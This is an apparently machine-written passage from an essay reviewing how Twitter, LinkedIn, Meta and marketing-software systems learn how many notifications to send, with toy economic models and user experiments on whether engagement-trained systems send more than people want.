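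However, a streak can coincide with a lower open rate without causing it. Someone who ignores every notification on weekdays and opens them all at weekends will have long streaks of ignored and opened notifications, no matter how many Twitter sends. The engineers couldn't tell from their logs how much of the pattern was causal, so they added a number, κ, for the share they assumed to be causal. Setting κ to 0 means assuming that ignored notifications do no lasting harm, so the system sends everything. They tried several values in the live test.

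The figures below compare each policy with Twitter's existing filter. The total opens column is calculated from the two columns before it, assuming the open rate is opens per notification sent.

| Policy | Notifications | Open rate | Total opens | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual daily limit | +16.78% | −11.97% | +2.8% | +0.41% |
| Learned, κ = 0.2, limit raised by 2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +1.7% | +0.20% |
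| Learned, κ = 0.4, usual limit | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.5% | −0.34% |
| Learned, κ = 0.6, limit raised by 1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | +0.2% | −0.22% |

The engineers favor the policy with κ at 0.2, which sent fewer notifications than the old filter while gaining daily users. But the learned policies are meant to maximize opens over time, and sending every notification produced more opens than any of them. Either the harm from too many notifications takes longer than 33 days to appear or the model overestimated it, and the test can't show which.

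It also shows how a company's metrics can influence the assumptions about users built into its system. A team that wanted the learned policy with the most daily users would pick κ = 0.2, the setting with the least assumed harm from notifications. That policy also sends the most notifications of the three. The daily limits differed too, so κ may not account for all of the difference.

### Why logs mislead

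Twitter built an explicit model of its users, whereas LinkedIn's engineers trained a neural network to estimate Q directly from logs. But logs contain only the results of decisions that the old policy made. If that policy never sent a sixth notification to people who had already had five that day, the logs contain no evidence of what a sixth would do.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with part of this by adding some randomness. For one week and a small share of users, the old policy still made most decisions, but occasionally the system chose at random whether to send or hold. This gave the network some examples of choices the old policy would have avoided.

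Even so, training on logs is unreliable. In a simulation of LinkedIn's notification queue, the engineers trained 128 policies on the same data with different settings, and only 38 did better than the policy that had produced the data.

LinkedIn therefore needs to judge a policy before any user experiences it. The usual method is to reweight the logged results of the old policy. If the new policy would send in some situation with probability 0.9 and the old one sent with probability 0.3, each logged result of sending there counts three times. These weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so ten such steps would give one user's history a weight of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and a few people could determine the whole estimate. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar states and weighting each step by how often the two policies would reach it, which makes the estimate steadier but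 less exact.

In a one-week live test, the policy that did best in this evaluation raised sessions by 0.30% compared with LinkedIn's existing system, which used an uplift threshold. It sent 3.49% fewer notifications, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. Unfollows per notification fell by only about 0.9%, so most of the drop in unfollows came from sending less, as the engineers say.

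The engineers rewarded this system only for visits and gave it no penalty for sending, yet it learned to send less than its predecessor. This is the best evidence among these papers that counting later visits can lead a policy to send less even when its only target is engagement. It fits the idea that a longer horizon brings the company's interests closer to the user's. The engineers acknowledge that one week is short and would like to know what happens over a year.

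### Conservative Q-learning

LinkedIn's next system covered urgent notifications too, such as one about a live video, where deciding not to send means dropping the notification for good. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a reward with three parts:

reward = w₁ × visits + w₂ × predicted clicks − w₃ × notifications sent

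Learning from logs also caused a subtler problem. Some of the network's estimates of Q are too high and others are too low. Since the system picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. Training then uses the inflated values to estimate the value of earlier decisions, so the error spreads. A system that learned from live users would eventually try the overrated action and get a worse result than it predicted, but a system that learns only from logs never gets that correction.

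*Conservative Q-learning* adds a penalty during training that holds such estimates down. With two actions, it is:

penalty = α × [log(e^Q(send) + e^Q(hold)) − Q(action in the log)]

The first term is large whenever either estimate is large, so training pushes high estimates down. The second term pushes up the estimate for the action the old policy took. If the network's estimates are 0.60 for sending and 0.45 for holding, the first term is about 1.22. With α at 1, the penalty is about 0.62 if the old policy sent in this situation and 0.77 if it held. Over many examples, the estimate for sending stays high only if the log contains enough support for it.

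In live tests against LinkedIn's best existing method, the difference was large:

| Change compared with the existing system | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |
| Sessions | No detectable change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |

Without the penalty, the system sent more notifications and LinkedIn lost weekly users. Errors in estimation caused this over-sending, which hurt the company as well as its users. LinkedIn noticed because of the drop in weekly users. It would have been less likely to detect the problem with these measures if the same errors had annoyed people who kept visiting anyway.

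"Conservative" here means staying close to decisions that are well represented in the log, not interrupting people less. If the old policy had sent at nearly every opportunity, the same penalty would have favored sending.

The test results were also much smaller than the offline estimates. Offline, policies with the penalty appeared to raise the main metrics by more than 10%, and most appeared to send 5% to 25% more notifications. Live percentages are smaller partly because they include visits unrelated to notifications, but Prabhakar and colleagues also found that their offline method consistently overestimates. When they compared six policies offline and online, the results matched best for notification volume and worst for weekly users, the slowest-moving of the measures they checked.

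People still choose the weights in the reward. When the engineers gave more weight to predicted visits, the resulting policies tended to send more notifications. So even when a system learns when to send, its makers strongly influence how much it sends by deciding how to weigh a visit against an interruption.

### Meta's learned frequency

Facebook also uses reinforcement learning to decide how many promotional notifications to schedule. Each day, the system described in *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* picks one of six preset frequencies for each user. The reward combines two daily metrics, which the company doesn't name, and subtracts a penalty for each notification in order to save computing resources.

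The engineers argue for looking ahead mainly because it can win back inactive users, not because it protects people from too many notifications. A short-sighted system would stop notifying an inactive user because no single notification is likely to bring them back. A system that looks far enough ahead can learn that several waves of notifications might turn the same person into a regular user. Looking further ahead can therefore lead to more notifications, and a person who becomes a regular user this way may or may not be glad of the new habit.

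The engineers used live results to adjust how far ahead the system looked, trying discount factors from 0.25 to 0.9. With one decision a day, a reward three days away counts for less than 2% of its value with a factor of 0.25, and about 73% with a factor of 0.9. In the earlier example of sending or waiting, a system with a factor of 0.25 would send.

Facebook also found that total volume drifted by 10% to 20% as behavior changed, enough to set off internal alarms. So the system picks the lowest frequency that achieves a set share of the possible gain, rather than the frequency with the highest value. Suppose the values of sending one to five notifications are 2.0, 2.5, 2.8, 2.95 and 3.0, and a sixth lowers the value to 2.9. The possible gain over sending one is 1.0. The system sends five if it must achieve all of that gain, but only three if 75% is enough, because three is the lowest number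 whose value reaches 2.75.

Here the last two notifications add very little even by the company's own measure, so giving up a little on that measure removes 40% of the interruptions. In practice the share mostly stayed between 75% and 100%. But the system adjusts the share to hit a total volume that a product team has chosen, and the share would rise again if the team wanted more.

Facebook tested the system on five types of notification, each with around 50 million users, against rules that people had written.

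| Notification type | Notifications | Daily metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | +6.6% |
| 2 | −7.6% | +11.7% |
| 3 | +0.9% | +17.2% |
| 4 | −5% | No clear change |
| 5 | +6.3% | +12.3% |

The same method lowered notification volume for three types and raised it for two. The engineers also tried removing the penalty for each notification, but engagement per notification fell, and they stopped those experiments early to avoid further harm. In this system, considering future outcomes was evidently not enough to keep volume at a level the company found acceptable.

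### Eleven months of automated marketing

Most of these tests lasted a few weeks at most. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a much longer one, which followed 8.8 million people who had stopped using a delivery app for food, groceries and other goods. All three authors work for aampe, which sells marketing software of the kind the study evaluates.

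The "agents" in the title are learning programs that choose the content, timing, frequency and channel of each message. They assemble messages from parts that marketers have written. They choose among options using *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws a number at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. Options with little data have wide ranges, so the programs still sometimes try them.

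The researchers randomly assigned about 90% of the people to the agents and kept 10% on the app's usual messaging. For four months marketers added material and adjusted the strategy, and then left the agents to run on their own for the next seven months.

| Change compared with usual messaging | First four months | Next seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a person opened the app from a push notification | +65.3% | +57% |
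| Days with any engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Days with a purchase or similar action | +0.3% | +0.2% |

Jeunen and colleagues conclude that the agents sustained their gains without human help, though the advantage was shrinking by the end. The claim is weak for purchases, because the margin of error in the second period, 0.27 percentage points, was larger than the effect.

The gap between the rows is more relevant to over-sending. The agents became far better at getting people to tap on notifications, but this barely changed how often people bought anything. Some taps may have replaced visits that people would have made anyway, or taps may have been so rare to begin with that even a 65% rise added few visits. A company that looked only at taps would have thought the system a huge success, and could have used that to justify sending many more notifications.

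The study doesn't report how many messages each group got or how many people opted out. The agents could choose how often to send, so part of the rise in taps may have come from sending more messages. An 11-month randomized comparison could reveal irritation that builds slowly, but only if someone measures it.

### What the rewards contain and omit

| System | Counts toward the reward or training target | Left out |
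|---|---|---|
| Duolingo texts, Yancey and Settles | A lesson soon after the reminder | Later effects, opt-outs |
| Meta hours, Liu and colleagues | Activity or clicks in each hour | Opt-outs |
| Twitter, O'Brien and colleagues | Opens, now and later | Opt-outs, value of what the user opened |
| LinkedIn queue, Yuan and colleagues | Visits, now and later | Clicks, unfollows, opt-outs |
| LinkedIn urgent notifications, Prabhakar and colleagues | Visits and predicted clicks, minus a charge for sending | Unfollows, opt-outs |
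| Meta frequency | Two daily metrics, minus a charge for sending | Irritation, unless one of the metrics reflects it |
| Marketing agents, Jeunen and colleagues | App opens, signs of interest, purchases | Opt-outs, as far as the study describes |

Systems that look ahead count some irritation indirectly, because a user who gives up on an app stops producing rewards. But leaving opt-outs out of the reward itself is a design choice. Yuan and colleagues note that the same method could treat disabling notifications as a negative reward. Several companies instead use such measures as *guardrails*, checking them during a test without training the system on them. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta would not release a new timing policy that raised the rate of opt-outs or disabled notifications, however much engagement it gained.

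A guardrail can catch a policy that quickly drives many people away. It is less likely to catch one that annoys them gradually, since people rarely opt out. It also doesn't reward a new policy for reducing irritation, so if the old policy already interrupted people more than they wanted, the new one can pass without interrupting them any less.

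## Theory: when an engagement target sends more than users want

A company that rewards its notification system only for engagement still loses some engagement when it annoys users, because some of them visit less or leave. Whether this keeps notification volume near the endorsed rate depends on how much of their annoyance turns into lost engagement. A small invented model helps show when volume stays near that rate.

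### One app and one user

Suppose that sending a user n notifications a day is worth 10n − n² to the company. The first notification adds 9, the second adds 7 and the fifth adds 1. A sixth would subtract 1, so the company sends 5.

Suppose the user gets the same benefit from the notifications, but each interruption subtracts 4 from it. Their net value from n notifications is 10n − n² − 4n, or 6n − n², which is highest at n = 3. The endorsed rate is therefore 3, while the company sends 5.

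If annoyed users visit less, the company bears a share s of the harm from interruptions. It then maximizes 10n − n² − 4sn, which is largest at n = 5 − 2s. It sends 4 notifications if it bears half of the harm, and 3 only if it bears all of it.

A company that targets engagement can also send fewer notifications than users want. Suppose each notification gives the user a further benefit of 6 that no engagement metric records, such as from a headline they read on the lock screen without opening the app. The user's net value becomes 12n − n², which is highest at 6 notifications, but the company still sends 5.

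| Share of the cost the company bears | Unrecorded benefit of each notification | Company sends | User's best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Half | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 6 | 3 | 6 |

In general, the company sends too many notifications if the harm from interruptions that doesn't affect the company is larger than the benefit it doesn't record. The last row shows how a simple fix can make things worse. If a company starts to count irritation in full but still can't measure the value of a headline read on the lock screen, it moves further from what the user wants.

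The model also helps explain the cuts described earlier, where companies such as Instagram and Pinterest sent fewer notifications without losing engagement. Suppose a company with a poor model of its users sends 7 notifications. The company gets a value of 21, and the user, who bears a cost of 4 per notification and has no unrecorded benefit, gets −7. If better modeling reduces the number to 5, the company's value rises to 25 and the user's to 5. Both gain, but the company still sends two more notifications than the user wants.

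The company may lose little by closing some of that gap. If it sends 4 notifications instead of 5, its value falls from 25 to 24, while the user's rises from 5 to 8.

Real users differ in ways that matter but may not show up in the data. Two people might respond to notifications in exactly the same way, even though one doesn't mind interruptions and the other loses 8 units of value from each. The first wants 5 notifications a day and the second wants 1. A policy trained only on their responses would send 5 to both.

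### Why the company bears so little of the cost

Most of the rewards described earlier reflect harm to users only where it reduces visits or clicks, and short tests capture only some of that reduction. Suppose half of the harm would reach the company as lost visits over a year, but only a tenth of those losses appear in the first two weeks. The right value of s is 0.5, but a two-week test would suggest 0.05, and the company would send 4.9 notifications on average instead of 4.

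Opt-outs give a company limited information about how many notifications users want. In the first version of the model, the user wants 3 notifications a day but gets a positive value from any number below 6. If they can only leave notifications on or turn them off, they will put up with 5 a day, because 5 is better than none, and will turn them off only when the number goes above 6. A company can therefore send many more notifications than users want and still have a low opt-out rate. It would learn more from a setting that let the user choose 3 than from an off switch.

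### Many apps sharing one person's attention

Many apps send notifications to the same person, and each interruption leaves less attention for the other apps. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, argue that attention is a *commons*, a resource that is hard to keep anyone from using and that each user depletes for others. In a shared fishing ground, the usual example, each fisher keeps the full value of their own catch but bears only part of the loss from overfishing.

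Extending the model shows how this could work with notifications. Suppose each notification now costs the user an amount equal to the total number they get that day, so the tenth app makes the other nine more annoying. Suppose also that every app bears the full cost of its own notifications, which is far more than real apps seem to do. No app bears the extra annoyance that it adds to the others' notifications. If each app chooses its best number given what the others send, the daily averages are:

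| Number of apps | Total they send | User's best total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

A user with one app gets as many notifications as they want, but a user with nine gets about two-thirds more than they want, even though each company fully accounts for the irritation its own notifications cause. An app that cut back alone would lose some of its own engagement, while the other eight would share the benefit of a less irritated user.

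The phone's operating system could in principle coordinate the apps. But *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) points out that when phones let apps label their notifications by urgency, an app can give all its notifications the highest priority. If apps do this, the labels no longer help the phone decide which notifications can wait.

The comparison with fishing is limited because people can block an app on their own phone, while fish can't keep boats away. Belgroun and colleagues acknowledge that people can in theory choose where to direct their attention, but argue that notifications and similar designs make this difficult. They also argue for a tax on capturing attention, which would make companies pay for the harm they cause. In the one-app model, a tax of 4 per notification would reduce the number sent from 5 to 3, which is the number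 the user wants. If the user also gets the unrecorded benefit of 6, they want 6 notifications, but the same tax would still result in 3. Setting such a tax therefore requires a decent estimate of both the harm and the benefits that companies don't measure.

### When people respond to things they don't want

So far, the user has known what they want, and the problem has come from what the company ignores. Kleinberg and colleagues, who gave the bowl of chips example, also model how people come to respond to things they don't want.

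They describe a person scrolling through a feed as having two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts to whatever is on the screen. The considered one looks ahead and judges whether the visit is worth the time. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, and when it does, the person goes on to the next item without thinking about whether to stop. The authors call p the *moreishness* of the content. After each item there is also a probability q that the considered side wants another. Items that the considered side wants have an average value v, and every item takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. This gives:

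- expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected value to the person = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the person wants, and the second covers the part where they can't stop.

In this example, v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish without making it better.

| Moreishness, p | Items viewed | Value to the person |
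|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stops visiting) | 0 |

The platform sees sessions keep getting longer until the person suddenly quits. Quitting is a very late warning, because the person's welfare has been falling since the first row. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the person no better off than if they had never visited.

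Longer sessions can also be good for the person. Suppose the platform instead keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.8 by finding content that holds the person's considered interest. They then view 5 items and get a value of 10. With p at 0.75 in the table, they also viewed 5 items but got a value of only 1, so the platform can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

Besides moreishness, a mismatch can arise when content is more engaging because it takes longer to give people what they came for, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A notification that says "See who won" instead of giving the score may similarly get more taps because it is less useful. But the paper also shows that engagement is a good guide to welfare when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. These conditions may roughly hold for an app whose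 notifications are mostly bank alerts or messages from friends.

The model describes feeds, so applying it to notifications is an extrapolation. In the model, a person's considered side decides whether to visit at all, which protects them from visits that would leave them worse off. According to the paper, this protection can fail when people come across a platform's content embedded somewhere else, because they never chose to visit. A notification may have the same effect, since it reaches people while they are doing something else. If they open it on impulse, they could keep returning to an app that their considered side would have avoided, and the sudden exit shown in the table might never happen. This seems plausible to me for some notifications, but the paper doesn't test it.

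The argument depends only on people sometimes responding to things they wouldn't endorse even afterward. It doesn't depend on treating the considered side as the real person, which one could object to. Someone might plan an evening without interruptions and then be very glad that a friend's message got through. In that case the impulsive response contained information that the plan lacked.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines what users can do about this. In its example, a person wants calm music while working, but other music keeps them listening for longer. Suppose the calm music keeps them listening for 4 songs and the other kind for 10. A platform that maximizes listening time will recommend the calm music only if the person starts listening to the other kind less than 40% as often. To change what the platform recommends, they have to turn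 down tempting music often enough and for long enough. With notifications, users would have to ignore some that they would like to open so that the system learns to send fewer.

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) also argues that platforms have an incentive to push people past the point where they would rationally stop. But it measures a platform's welfare by how many posts people see, so the conclusion follows largely from the definition. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarizes work on both sides. Anwar and Hardt model how a recommender can steer people toward options that engage them but leave them less satisfied. In a large field experiment, however, Donnelly and colleagues found that personalized rankings gave people substantially more value than a standard bestseller list. So learning from behavior can help people a great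 deal even if it sometimes gets their preferences wrong.

### How much use people wouldn't choose in advance

The best-known estimate of this mismatch comes from a 2020 experiment on phone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

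Researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

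Separately, the researchers gave a random group an optional tool for setting daily time limits on each app. In that group, 78% set limits that affected their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted.

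The headline estimate, that temptation accounts for 31% of use in the long run, combines these results. In the payment results, reducing use by an hour a day took an incentive of about $2.68 per hour. The limit tool cut use by about 24 minutes a day, or 0.4 hours, in its first three weeks. Assuming that the limits removed all temptation, temptation affected use as much as an incentive of about 0.4 × $2.68, or $1.09 per hour. The researchers also estimate that, through habit, an extra minute a day for three weeks leads to about a third of a minute a day in the next three weeks and a tenth of a minute a day in the three weeks after that. Over the long run, habit roughly doubles the effect of temptation, from 24 minutes a day to 48.

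The observed effect of the limits therefore accounts for about 16 of the 31 percentage points, and the rest comes from projecting the habit forward. If habits weaken as people use their phones less, as the projection assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits.

Some of the other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The limits may not have removed all temptation, and the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to look more like the American population. Other features of the study could make the estimate too high. The surveys guided people to set limits that matched their stated ideals, which may have led them to cut more than they otherwise would have. People also spent about half of the time the limits saved on other apps on the same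 phone.

In their update, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. They also note that short videos have become much more common since 2020, so the figure could be different today.

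People can use an app more than they want to and still benefit from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users a total of about $20 billion a year. The estimates they cite for the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

The experiment supports the premise that engagement can overstate what people want, and for some people by a lot. It doesn't show that 31% of notifications are unwanted, because the researchers didn't vary notifications or measure how much use they prompted. People might have had similar self-control problems with apps that sent no notifications.

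### Whether retention solves the problem

Someone at one of these companies might reply that people who get too many notifications eventually leave, so a company that cares about retention over several years bears most of the harm itself. In the model, s then approaches 1 and the company sends what users want. Some evidence supports this. LinkedIn's system learned to send less when it counted later visits, and Facebook reported that people who got fewer notifications were using it more by the end of a year. Retention could also correct under-sending, if people keep an app because they like reading its headlines on the lock screen.

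Kleinberg and colleagues offer a version of this reply. They suggest that a platform track how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Suppose the earlier example includes a second person, whose time is worth 2 elsewhere instead of 1. With moreishness at 0.4, both people visit and view about 2.7 items each. If the platform raises moreishness to 0.75, the first person views 5 items and the second stops coming. Average session length nearly doubles, but the number of active users halves, so the company can see that something is wrong.

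However, the first person is still there, getting a value of 1, down from more than 3. Retention measures whether people would rather stay than leave, a much lower standard than whether they get the number of notifications they want. In the one-app model, the user prefers 5 notifications to none, so the threat of leaving doesn't bring the number down to 3. An equally good rival app that sent 3 would, because the user could switch to it and raise their value from 5 to 9.

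The reply therefore depends on people having a better alternative, which they may not have with social apps. Allcott and colleagues point out that a social network is worth more to each person when more people use it, which helps a few large platforms capture most of users' attention and may weaken their incentive to compete by treating users well. They also cite evidence that some people stay on a platform they wish didn't exist because they fear missing out. Someone who could easily replace a meditation app that sends too many reminders may not be able to replace the app where their family shares photos.

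People also need to judge correctly how an app affects them. Participants in the experiment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, and the researchers estimate that they underestimated their temptation by about a quarter. Someone who expects to have more self-control next month has less reason to leave now. When the study began, only 5% were using an app to limit their phone use, though many proved willing to pay for one.

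Habit weakens the reply further, because it raises retention whether or not people endorse the habit. Someone who is brought back to an app by notifications every day for a month may keep coming back afterward because they are used to it. A retention metric would count this as a success, just as if the person had discovered that they really liked the app.

Even then, the company has to care about the future and run tests long enough to connect lost users with the notifications that drove them away. A company that expects to be sold next year, or a team whose bonus depends on this quarter's daily users, has less reason to wait for those results.

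Apparent theoretical support for the reply can depend on how a paper defines welfare. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI search service that chooses between answers with and without ads while trying to win subscribers. It finds that the policy that maximizes revenue matches the one that maximizes welfare, except where the two choices bring in similar revenue. But it defines welfare as the company's payoff plus the user's benefit. If ads increase the company's payoff by 5 and reduce the user's benefit by 3, showing ads raises welfare by 2, so both policies choose ads even though the user is worse off.

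## Experiments that cut, batched or silenced notifications

If people who get too many notifications eventually use an app less, a long enough experiment should show it. Facebook ran one for a year. University researchers have run shorter experiments in which they silenced people's phones or batched their notifications, and measured how people felt as well as what they did.

### Facebook's year of few notifications

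In Facebook's yearlong test, people who got only a few notifications visited less at first but more by the end. In a passage that exde601e quotes, the team says it kept the experiment going on a hunch that the early loss was avoidable, since people who were more satisfied with Facebook ought to use it more. The team attributes the later gain to "organic" use, meaning visits that no notification prompted, and says that satisfaction rose too.

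*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on how companies measure slow effects, reports that in the same test, time spent fell at first but ended above the control group's. Together, the two accounts suggest that people visited Facebook more often and spent more total time on it.

The test also changed which notifications people got. Facebook had surveyed users about notifications, and the team recommends sending only the most relevant, such as those that a model predicts would be rated 5 out of 5. A rating is closer to an endorsement than a click is because it is a judgment about the notification, and makers of AI assistants could train on predicted ratings too. But a rule based only on the chance of a top rating can make odd choices. Suppose one notification has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1, and another is certain to get a 4. The rule ranks the first higher, although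 its expected rating is only 3.4. Ratings of single notifications also don't show when someone is getting too many in a day.

The passages that exde601e quotes don't give the number of participants, define "a few", state the size of the gain or explain how the team measured satisfaction. According to the blog, the chart shows "on-site" notifications, which may mean the ones inside Facebook. If the test didn't change push notifications, it is weaker evidence about interruptions.

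It's also hard to tell whether people benefited from fewer notifications or from better ones. A third group that received the same small number, chosen by predicted clicks, would have separated the two effects. Even so, satisfaction and use rose together, which suggests that Facebook had been sending notifications above the endorsed rate, at least of the kinds the test removed. The published account doesn't show how far above, or whether "a few" was the right number.

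### How long a test has to run

According to *Evaluating for the long term*, when social media companies change how they rank content, about half of the eventual effect on daily active users appears within around a month. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect, a 14-day test 28% and a 33-day test 53%. LinkedIn, Douyin and Twitter ran the tests described earlier for about those lengths of time.

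The effect in Facebook's result changed direction over time, rather than only building up slowly. That can happen when cutting notifications does immediate harm but brings a delayed benefit. In an invented example, sending fewer notifications reduces visits by 1% at once, while lower irritation eventually adds 1.5%, with half of the remaining gain arriving every four months. A 33-day test would show a loss of about 0.7%. Visits would recover after a little more than six months and be about 0.3% above their original level after a year. A company that stopped the test at 33 days would conclude that notifications were good for business.

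Such reversals may be uncommon. Most industry participants in the same paper agreed that an effect's size often changes after the first few days, but they were not talking about its direction. They disagreed about how much these changes would affect a company's decisions. Since companies choose which results to publish, one reversal at Facebook doesn't show how often cutting notifications helps.

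### Ads that people learn to ignore

Google found a similar pattern in advertising. In the post *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe *ads blindness* and *ads sightedness*, changes in how inclined people are to interact with the ads on Google's search results page. In the research paper behind the post, Hohnhold and colleagues distinguish an ad policy's short-term effect, which a company sees during an experiment, from its final effect after people have changed their behavior in response.

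*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains that showing more ads raises revenue at first, but the extra ads are worse than the ones Google was already showing. As the average quality falls, people look at and click on ads less, and they come back less often. Google found that showing fewer ads reduced revenue in the short term but increased it in the long term, and according to the post, the company cut ads on mobile devices by 50%.

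Suppose a results page has four ads with an average click rate of 5%, or 0.20 clicks per page. Dropping the worst one leaves three with an average of 6%, or 0.18 clicks, so Google loses a tenth of its clicks. If people then learn that the ads are worth reading and click 15% more often, the total rises to about 0.21, which is more than the page got with four ads.

People could learn to ignore notifications in the same way, but this would protect them less than learning to ignore ads does. Someone scanning search results can skip an ad with almost no effort, whereas a notification may interrupt them before they decide to ignore it. Google's measures are also commercial, so even if three ads bring in the most money over several years, people might still prefer one.

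LinkedIn got a different result with ads. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied how many ads members saw and found that, over three months, the long-term impact was much smaller than the short-term one. A company that fully counts delayed harm may therefore still find a high volume worthwhile.

### Two weeks of students' phones

University researchers don't control Facebook's notification policy, so they change the settings on people's phones instead. For *Silence Your Phones*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) recruited 221 students at the University of British Columbia. The students spent one week with alerts on and their phones within sight or reach, and another with sounds, vibrations and flashing lights off and their phones out of sight. The researchers randomized the order.

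At the end of each week, students rated how often they had experienced 18 symptoms that doctors use to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, such as being easily distracted or having difficulty waiting their turn. They reported more inattention and hyperactivity in the week with alerts. Students who were more inattentive also reported lower productivity and well-being, though this finding is a correlation.

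Psychologists often express the size of such effects as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kushlev and colleagues recruited enough students to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, which an individual might barely notice.

The study compared a week when students were unusually easy to interrupt with an unusually quiet one, so the difference is probably larger than it would be for someone who simply turned off alerts. Moving the phone out of sight may also have helped on its own. The students knew which week was which, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected.

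### One day without notifications

In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello (2017) had thirty volunteers, most of them office workers, students or university staff, turn off notifications on all their devices for 24 hours and keep their usual settings for another 24. Half started with the silent day. The researchers had planned to run each condition for a week, but many people refused to go that long without notifications.

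Participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. The effect size is *Cliff's delta*, the chance that a rating from the silent day is higher than one from the normal day, minus the chance that it is lower.

| How people felt | Normal day | Silent day | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| As responsive as usual | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.54 |
| Distracted | 2.6 | 1.9 | −0.32 |
| Productive | 3.4 | 3.9 | +0.33 |
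| Worried about missing notifications | 1.8 | 2.9 | +0.42 |
| Connected with their social group | 3.9 | 3.1 | −0.34 |
| Often turned on the phone to check | 3.1 | 3.5 | +0.18 |
| Stressed | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.07 |

Stress differed widely between people, which the average does not show. In interviews, eleven participants described benefits, including one who felt "liberated". Nine said they had been anxious about missing something, and eight said they had missed something important or urgent. One missed a group chat about signing a birthday card. Another spent the afternoon with phone in hand because a friend had become angry about a slow reply.

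The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. With the more usual two-sided test, if silence had no effect, the chance of seeing a difference in checking at least this large would be about 6%, just above the conventional 5% cutoff. The increases in worry and productivity would still be statistically significant.

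People's later behavior is more informative about the endorsed rate. After the trial, 22 of the 30 participants said they planned to disable some notifications or use a do-not-disturb mode more often. Two years later, 13 said they had followed through fully and 4 partly. People rarely change these settings, so this is fairly strong evidence that some participants had been getting more notifications than they wanted. But the study had no control group over those two years, and people may say they kept a plan when a researcher reminds them of it.

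Their plans also varied by app. Several wanted to keep alerts from WhatsApp or text messages but turn off those from social media. So their endorsed rate was lower for some kinds of notification, but perhaps not for messages from friends.

Pielot and Rello describe an earlier study in which Iqbal and Horvitz had 20 office workers turn off their work email alerts for a week. Most checked email on impulse less often, and some realized they could concentrate better. But all 20 turned the alerts back on afterward because they valued knowing what had arrived. So the same person can find notifications disruptive and still endorse them.

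### Batches, hourly delivery and none

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues recruited smartphone owners in India through an online labor market and installed an app that controlled when notifications appeared. After a normal week, the researchers randomly assigned people to spend two weeks getting notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. Everyone could still open any app to look for messages.

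The main analysis covers the 237 people who completed at least three-quarters of the daily surveys. The table gives Cohen's d for each condition compared with usual delivery. An asterisk marks differences that would arise less than 5% of the time if the condition had no effect.

| Outcome | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted | −0.48* | −0.43* | −0.74* |
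| Inattention | −0.65* | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56* | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Perceived productivity | +0.58* | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.56* |
| Phone-related fear of missing out | +0.43* | +0.32 | +0.60* |
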